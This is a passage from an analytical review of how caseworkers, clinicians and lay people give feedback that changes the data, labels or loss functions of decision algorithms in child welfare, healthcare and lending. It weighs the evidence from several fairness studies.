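This does not prove that workers recognised the errors. A worker may have heard something alarming in a call and acted on it without wondering whether the score was right. Workers could also look up the original records, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. New staff who had always relied on a score might do worse.

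The overrides do not seem to have led anyone to the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found it if the tool had shown the values behind each score, though the workers might also have trusted those values and stopped checking the records.

An agency could learn more from overrides by counting them. Suppose workers override 10% of low scores overall, but 40% of those for cases recorded as having no previous reports. Developers would then have a reason to check whether those records are correct. Overrides that cluster around a protected attribute are harder to interpret, because the workers may be prejudiced. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and this widened the racial gap in detention.

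In Allegheny County, by contrast, overrides reduced the racial gap in investigations. Using the corrected data, Stapleton and colleagues calculated that decisions based on the score alone would have led to investigations for 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers who used the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who thought that a prison sentence from ten years ago had no bearing on a family's present situation. Developers could act on that objection because it concerns a feature the model uses.

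A smaller gap does not show that the decisions were better. In the first analysis, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but after the correction it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now think neither result supports a clear conclusion.

Grimon and Mills provide stronger evidence that workers and algorithms can complement each other. From November 2020 to March 2022, the Colorado county's teams saw a similar score for a randomly chosen subset of 4,681 children. These children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated the same share of cases overall. The effect on a broader index of harm was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

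The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. The algorithm mainly used the family's history and had no information about the current allegation, which the teams had just heard. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score let them spend less effort on the history and concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse alone, but the trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions. Only about 170 of the children were Black, so the trial also provides little evidence about racial bias.

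Not every professional adds useful information. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which only some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers then trained a model on additional facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances. It became better at predicting the decisions of the more successful judges and worse at predicting those of the others. The successful judges may have been better at judging which of these facts mattered.

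### Who counts as an expert

In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that mention experts. Many did not define "expert", and few sought knowledge from outside formal education or professional certification. Experts often did routine work such as labelling data, which makes little use of what they know about how a service operates.

Professionals are a good group to start with because they see many cases, they know the rules for filling in the records, and their employer can give them time and access. A benefit claimant may know why their own address changed four times in a year, but not how often this happens to other claimants.

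However, professionals may have produced the biased labels themselves. The selection panel at St George's would probably have found little wrong with Franglen's program, because it copied their choices. Evans, the junior administrator who raised concerns, would not have counted as an expert. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had medical training and knew their patients, but they corrected little of the bias in the care programme.

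Professionals' records can also contradict each other. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* finds that structured risk scores in child-welfare files often did not match caseworkers' notes about a family's risk. A caseworker might notice this mismatch, but a developer who trained a model on the scores alone would not. Caseworkers might also have written the notes to justify decisions they had already made.

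The people a system makes decisions about can see other faults. Amsterdam's welfare clients questioned whether the city should use such a model at all. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research on families who experience heavy surveillance and arbitrary decisions by child-welfare agencies. This surveillance and these decisions then become part of the data. For example, five earlier reports may suggest a dangerous home to a caseworker, but the parents may know that all five came from one hostile neighbour.

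Affected people want different things, and they do not always oppose algorithms. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites studies in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefits in some proposed uses. People who volunteer for a consultation may have had unusually bad experiences, so developers can't assume that their cases are typical.

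FairAware found no significant difference between HR employees and job seekers on any of the main measures. With 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, so it does not settle which group is better at finding bias.

It therefore seems best to ask both groups about the same records and look closely at the entries where they disagree. Some disagreements are about facts developers can check, such as whether the five reports had a single source. Others are about values, such as whether an old prison sentence should count against a parent, and neither professional training nor personal experience gives anyone the final say on those.

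## How feedback from domain users changes the data

When a caseworker points out that five reports about a family all came from one neighbour, the model stays the same until a developer acts on the comment. The developer could merge the five reports into one, add a feature that counts separate callers, or leave the records alone. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) sets out the options in a taxonomy.

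### From a comment to a change in training

A learning algorithm looks for the model with the lowest total loss over the training cases, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. Feedback can therefore change the dataset (including its labels and weights), the loss function (which determines how much each kind of error matters), or the set of models the algorithm may choose from, which Chen and colleagues call the parameter space.

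The taxonomy also separates feedback about particular cases from feedback about general principles. The table applies it to comments a nurse might make about a model that predicts strokes.

| Comment | What developers could do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "This patient did have a stroke" | Correct the label | Dataset |
| "We hardly ever see people from the islands" | Collect cases there, or give the existing ones more weight | Dataset |
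| "It matters whether the patient lives alone" | Add a feature | Parameter space |
| "Missing a stroke is much worse than an unnecessary scan" | Make missed strokes count more | Loss function |

Adding a feature changes the parameter space because the model then has another weight to set.

Developers can often act on one comment in several ways. Chen and colleagues imagine a public official who says that a project's chance of funding should rise with the number of people it serves. The developers could add or remove training cases until the data show this pattern. They could also allow only models that follow the rule, or penalise models that break it, which would still permit exceptions when the data strongly favour them.

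A penalty usually enters the loss function like this:

new loss = old loss + λ × penalty

The number λ determines how much accuracy the developers will give up to narrow a gap between groups. Suppose a bank employee says that approval rates differ too much between two towns. One model makes 100 errors and has a gap of 20 percentage points, while another makes 106 errors and has a gap of 8 points. If each point of the gap counts as λ errors, the totals are 100 + 20λ and 106 + 8λ, so the algorithm picks the second model only if λ is above 0.5. The employee does not specify λ, so the developers have to choose it, and the employee may never learn that they did.

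Some comments are too vague to act on. In another of the paper's examples, a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts reoffending has only "a general sense of what the model should not do". The developer could show the lawyer pairs of defendants, ask whether the model should treat the two alike, and work out a rule from the answers.

The taxonomy is useful as a list of options, but it includes no guidance on choosing among them. Many of the techniques it covers were also not designed for non-technical experts. It leaves out one important kind of feedback, the advice not to use a model at all. Chen and colleagues agree that developers must take such advice seriously, but do not discuss it further. Amsterdam's Participation Council gave this advice about Smart Check, and no change to the data, loss function or parameter space could have satisfied the council.

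### Healthcare workers who corrected synthetic patients

Bhattacharya and colleagues, whose measures of representation appeared earlier, tested whether healthcare workers could improve a dataset themselves. They used the records of 4,303 patients to build a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from 17 features. The model was right 93% of the time, but the dataset had few records from some groups of patients.

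The 35 participants were 12 physicians, 12 nurses and 11 other workers, such as paramedics and medical researchers. The researchers recruited them online and used a questionnaire to test their knowledge of diabetes, but did not check their credentials individually. After watching tutorial videos, each participant had up to 30 minutes to do the following:

1. Look through the features to find groups with few patients or poor predictions.
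2. Choose which groups needed more records, and how many. CTGAN, the generator described earlier, then produced synthetic patients.
3. Check the synthetic patients, and edit or delete any that looked wrong. The system showed the model's prediction for each one and how confident it was.
4. Retrain the model on the real and synthetic records together, look at the new accuracy, and start again if time allowed.

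The model's accuracy rose for 24 participants, by 2.1% on average, and stayed the same for the other 11. The participants who raised it made over 28% more edits to diagnostic measures, such as blood sugar, but did not make more edits overall. This suggests that medical knowledge helped, because the generator seems to have made the most mistakes in those values.

The comparison with an automated method is less convincing. That method searched for the generator settings that gave the best representation, and its model reached 93.8% accuracy. The paper reports that participants did 1.3% better on average, but this figure seems to describe only the participants who improved the model. If 24 people gained 2.1% and 11 gained nothing, the average gain for all 35 was about 1.4%, which puts them only about 0.6% ahead of the automated method.

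The automated method was also a weak baseline. It could not edit records, and it was set up only to improve representation, while participants were told to protect accuracy as well. To isolate the value of medical knowledge, the researchers would have needed to give the same tool to a group of people without that knowledge.

Of the 35 participants, 31 improved the representation scores, by about 4% for the representation rate and 6% for coverage, and nobody made them worse. Synthetic patients raise these scores whether or not they are realistic, so higher scores don't necessarily mean better data. Some participants generated more than 50,000 synthetic patients. When participants requested more synthetic patients than a group had real ones, the original model was less accurate on the unedited records, which contained many abnormal values.

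Physicians improved the representation rate more than the other participants did, perhaps because they considered all types of features. Nurses tended to neglect diagnostic measures, and the other workers neglected lifestyle features.

The participants' corrections may also have created a new problem. After the task, the dataset had fewer outliers, but its features were more strongly correlated, which lowered its overall quality score. One participant described checking synthetic patients with a very low body mass index and very high blood pressure, because thin people generally have low blood pressure. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that such edits made the data more realistic. That is possible, but some thin people do have high blood pressure. If experts "correct" every unusual patient, the model will learn about typical members of a small group and may do worse on the rest. Comparing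 the edited data with new, real patients from the same groups would show which explanation is right.

The study did not report whether the model's errors became more equal between men and women or between ethnic groups. Nobody used the retrained models to treat patients. Participants trusted the system about 7% more after the task, which is a benefit only if that trust is warranted.

### How much control should users have?

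Editing records is slow, so developers might prefer to let software do the work and ask experts only to approve it. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, compared the two approaches with 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers, some still in training. The dataset, on diabetes in women, had known flaws, including many zeros in place of measurements.

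Half of the participants had manual control, choosing which features to keep and setting upper and lower limits on the values. The other half saw a list of problems that software had found, such as outliers and duplicate records, and chose which ones the software should correct. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model several times.

Among participants with manual control, 84% raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of those who used automatic corrections. About 71% of the manual group's attempts succeeded, against 51% of the automatic group's. Manual control took more clicks, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or thought they understood it.

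These results support giving experts some direct control, but higher accuracy does not always mean a better model. Suppose a model is right for 90% of 800 younger patients and 70% of 200 older ones, or 86% overall. If a user sets an upper age limit that removes the older patients, and the developers test the model only on the remaining patients, measured accuracy rises to 90% even though the model is no more accurate for either group. The older patients could be worse off, because the model no longer learns from their data. The study measured only overall accuracy, so it would not have shown this.

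Some participants were uneasy about having this much power over medical data. One said that "incorrect changes can be too risky". The paper recommends combining the two approaches but does not test the combination.

Medical images present a different problem, because an expert cannot correct an X-ray by changing a number. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for images that show several conditions at once. Rare diseases have few training images, and some conditions often appear together. For example, a chest X-ray may show both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so a model can confuse the signs of one with those of the other. This is a bias between diseases, and it does not necessarily put any group of patients at a disadvantage.

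MEDebiaser first trains a model without asking physicians to annotate every image. It then highlights the part of each image that most influenced the prediction, and ranks the images so that physicians can concentrate on the problematic ones. If the model has used the lungs to detect an enlarged heart, the physician marks the correct area. The system then retrains the model with a loss function that penalises both wrong predictions and reliance on the wrong part of the image. In the taxonomy, this is a case where comments on individual images change the loss function.

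Physicians do not need to understand the training process, and engineers have a separate display of performance measures. This division of labour makes sense because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a physician may find the highlighted areas convincing even when the model has become less useful, and engineers can detect that from the performance measures. In their evaluation, the system reduced bias and made collaboration more efficient.

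### When lay people marked loan decisions as unfair

Loan applicants may have opinions about which decisions are fair. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) asked people without a background in AI to judge a lending model, then changed the model to match their judgements.

In the first study, 58 participants had 20 minutes to look through 1,000 applications. They could see what the model had decided and mark each decision as fair or unfair. They could also change how much weight the model gave to a feature, but they did not see how their feedback affected the model.

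The researchers turned these opinions into labels. When a participant called a decision unfair, the researchers added the applicant to the training data with the opposite decision as the label. Nobody knew whether these applicants would have repaid, so the new labels recorded only participants' opinions of the decisions. The researchers weighted the cases so that the feedback would count as much as the original 70,000 records.

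The second study, with 66 participants, let people see the effects of their feedback. Each participant had their own copy of the model, which the system retrained after every change. The screen then showed the new approval and error rates by gender, age and marital status, and participants could undo their last change.

After each study, the researchers also combined everyone's feedback in a single model. The table shows its accuracy and, for each attribute, the impact ratio of the least favoured group, where 1 means equal approval rates.

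| | Study 1: before | Study 1: labels changed | Study 2: before | Study 2: labels changed | Study 2: labels and weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Gender ratio | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status ratio | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age ratio | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In the first study, all three ratios improved slightly, and the gaps in true positive rates narrowed. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points, or 2.5% of its original value. Acceptances became less equally reliable for men and women, a trade-off one might expect when base rates differ. The paper gives no margin of error for these small improvements, so some may be due to chance.

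The averages also hide disagreement between participants. When Taka and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's feedback, about a quarter of the participants made the gender ratio worse. They could have done so without wanting to discriminate. More participants changed the weight of car ownership than of any other feature, and they typically thought it should matter less. Someone who overturns rejections of people without cars will help both men and women, and the gap between them could move in either direction.

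The second study's results were worse on most measures. Changing labels improved the ratio only for marital status. When the researchers also used the participants' feature weights, all three ratios fell, and the age ratio dropped from 0.68 to 0.53. The paper says that the gender ratio stayed above 0.8, a common threshold for concern, but it did so only when the weights were left out. The paper's conclusion that feedback can improve fairness is correct for some measures, but it gives a more favourable impression than these figures do.

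In the participants' personal models, approval rates became less equal across age groups, with the age ratio falling by about 6% on average, but the differences in error rates between the groups narrowed by about the same proportion.

The studies do not establish whether showing people the effects of their feedback helps. The second study used a much smaller training set than the first, started from a fairer model, and had no comparison group that worked without seeing the effects. Participants also saw only their own copy of the model. They could undo a change that harmed their copy, but they could not see or undo the effects when the researchers combined the feedback of all 66 participants.

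The participants may not have wanted the outcomes that the researchers measured. Before the task, 31 of them said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, and 25 said that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged. The first view is closer to what FairAware calls what-if fairness, and the combined model hardly changed on that measure.

### Repairing labels where experts agree

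Asking for feedback takes time, but organisations already have thousands of their experts' decisions on file. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses these decisions to correct labels that measure the wrong thing. Its main example is the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County. The county's model predicts whether a child will have to leave home, but call workers want to know whether the child is at risk. A family may need help even if nobody would consider removing the child.

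The researchers reason that when experienced workers nearly always make the same decision about a type of case, they probably know something that the recorded outcome misses. If several workers had assessed each call, the researchers could simply count how often they agreed. But only one worker assesses each call, so they have to estimate agreement:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions from the recorded facts about each family.
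2. Find the calls for which this model is at least 95% sure of the decision, and the worker did make that decision.
3. Exclude calls where the prediction depends too much on one or a few workers.
4. For the calls that remain, replace the recorded outcome with the workers' decision. Leave all other labels alone.
5. Train the final model on this mixture of labels.

The third step is necessary because the county does not assign calls at random. If one person works most night shifts and investigates every call about a certain problem, the model will predict those decisions confidently, even though it has learned one worker's habit.

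To detect this, the researchers estimate how much a prediction would change if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They rank the workers from most to least influential and calculate

centre of influence = Σ (j × sⱼ) / Σ sⱼ

where sⱼ is the influence of the worker in position j. Suppose there are four workers, with influences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The centre is then 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. If the influences are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is only 1.06, which shows that one worker dominates. For the hotline, the researchers required a centre above 4 and at least 80% of the influence to push towards the predicted decision. They also accepted cases where no worker had any noticeable influence.

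The method can also supply missing labels by using an agreed dismissal as the label for calls that nobody investigated.

The change also affects what the final score means. Suppose workers investigated 97 of 100 calls about families with a particular history, and 5 of the children later had to leave home. A model trained on outcomes would give such families a score of about 0.05, while one trained on the new labels would give them about 0.97. For other families, the score might still be close to the probability that the child will leave home. Call workers would need to know that the same score could mean different things for different families.

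### What happens when the experts share a bias

Agreement among experts is useful only if they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that replacing recorded outcomes with experts' decisions keeps the labels at least as accurate if, in the replaced cases, the decisions are correct at least as often as the recorded outcomes. This condition cannot be checked from the data.

The researchers tested the method on emergency department records, with 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was whether a patient was later hospitalized, but some patients who were not hospitalized also needed priority. Because the researchers had defined who needed priority, they could compare each model's predictions with the truth. The table gives each model's AUC.

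| Simulated experts | Recorded outcomes only | With labels from expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at random for one type of patient, accurate for the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method still worked well when only some experts shared a bias, or when the bias affected only some of their decisions. But when every expert turned away every woman, the method treated the prejudice as expertise, and its predictions became much worse than those of a model that did not use the experts' input.

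Such extreme prejudice is rare, but milder prejudice can also affect the labels if few people in a group need help. Suppose 100 women have similar records, and 20 of them need priority. Fair experts would turn away 80%, which is below the 95% threshold, so the method would keep the recorded outcomes. If biased experts also turn away 16 of the 20 women who need priority, they turn away 96%. The method would treat this as agreement and label all 96 women as not needing priority, including the 16 whom the experts wrongly turned away.

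De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after the labels change, and treating a large shift as a warning sign. In the simulation where all experts turned away all women, the gap between men and women shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the less extreme cases of bias. A large shift doesn't prove there is a problem, though. If doctors had corrected the labels in the hospital algorithm that used costs, the share of Black patients selected should also have changed a lot.

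The researchers then applied the method to 46,544 hotline calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its scoring tool. With the new labels, more of the highest-scoring calls were ones that had led to services for the family or to a finding that the allegations were justified. The model remained about as good at predicting which children would leave home. This is encouraging because the model had not been trained on services or findings. But staff of the same agency decided both, and if they shared the call workers' prejudices, the new model would look better because its scores matched those prejudices.

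Among the highest-scoring quarter of calls, the share involving at least one Black child hardly changed, from about 49% with the old labels to 50% with the new ones. Among all calls, it was 40%. The method therefore did not seem to add racial bias in this case, but it did not remove any existing bias.

### Checking a change before keeping it

A user who can retrain a model repeatedly may end up fitting it to the test cases. Suppose a hospital tests its model on 200 patients, and each of a nurse's changes alters the predictions for 20 of them. If a change is useless, each altered prediction is as likely to become right as wrong. Accuracy will then typically move up or down by about 2 percentage points by luck. If the nurse tries 20 useless changes and keeps the best one, we can expect an apparent gain of about 4 points.

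The solution is to keep a second set of test cases that nobody looks at until the work is finished. The healthcare studies encouraged participants to retrain several times and watch the accuracy, so some of their gains may be of this kind. In their guidelines, Bhattacharya and colleagues do recommend a final test on untouched data. The second loan study has a related weakness. It is inconsistent about whether the 100 applications that participants judged were a separate sample or part of the test set. If they were in the test set, the combined model learned from some of the cases used to test it.

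Testing a model on cases that users left untouched does not help if the labels share the bias of the training data. A recruiter who correctly points out that raters undervalued women may then seem to make the model less accurate. The fall in accuracy in the loan studies is easier to interpret because the test labels recorded whether people had difficulty repaying. The drop probably reflects a real cost to the lender, unless difficulty repaying is a poor measure of who deserves a loan.

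Conflicting feedback is harder to deal with. Developers can take an average or a majority vote, but Chen and colleagues point out that every way of combining opinions favours some people over others. If seven caseworkers want to keep a feature and three want to remove it, a majority vote keeps it, even if only those three have worked with the families it affects. Developers would learn more by asking for reasons first. If two caseworkers disagree about whether an address is out of date, for example, they can check it, which may settle the disagreement without a vote.

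Taka and colleagues raise the possibility of "bad actors" who deliberately make a model less fair. Discarding feedback from anyone who makes a fairness measure worse would also exclude people who sincerely prefer another measure, and the developers would be deciding what fairness means before asking anyone. In the first loan study, this rule would have removed about a quarter of the participants if the developers had chosen the gender ratio, and a different set of people if they had chosen the gap in true positive rates.

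Review by both domain users and machine-learning experts seems the most promising safeguard against new bias, because each group can notice mistakes that the other would miss. For example, a doctor may recognise that an age limit excludes the patients who most need help, and a developer can calculate how many patients it removes and whether the model gets worse for them. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend such joint oversight in their study of user control, along with approval by peers and tests on representative data before wide use. However, participants in the healthcare and loan studies worked alone, so the studies do not show how well joint review works. Approval by peers would also give little protection against a prejudice that the whole profession shares, as the simulation with the 20 experts shows.

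Showing users the effect of each change is worthwhile if they can see what happens to each group's error rates in the model that the organisation plans to use, with other people's changes included. The loan study instead showed people their own copy of the model, and the healthcare studies emphasised overall accuracy. The display would also have to be simple. In the second loan study, 17 participants said they had too much information or too little time, and 35 said they had relied at least partly on intuition.

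Developers should store the original records separately and log who changed what, and why. They can then reverse a change that turns out to be wrong, as Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend. The log would also help a later reviewer tell whether a label records what happened to a patient or what a nurse thought should have happened.
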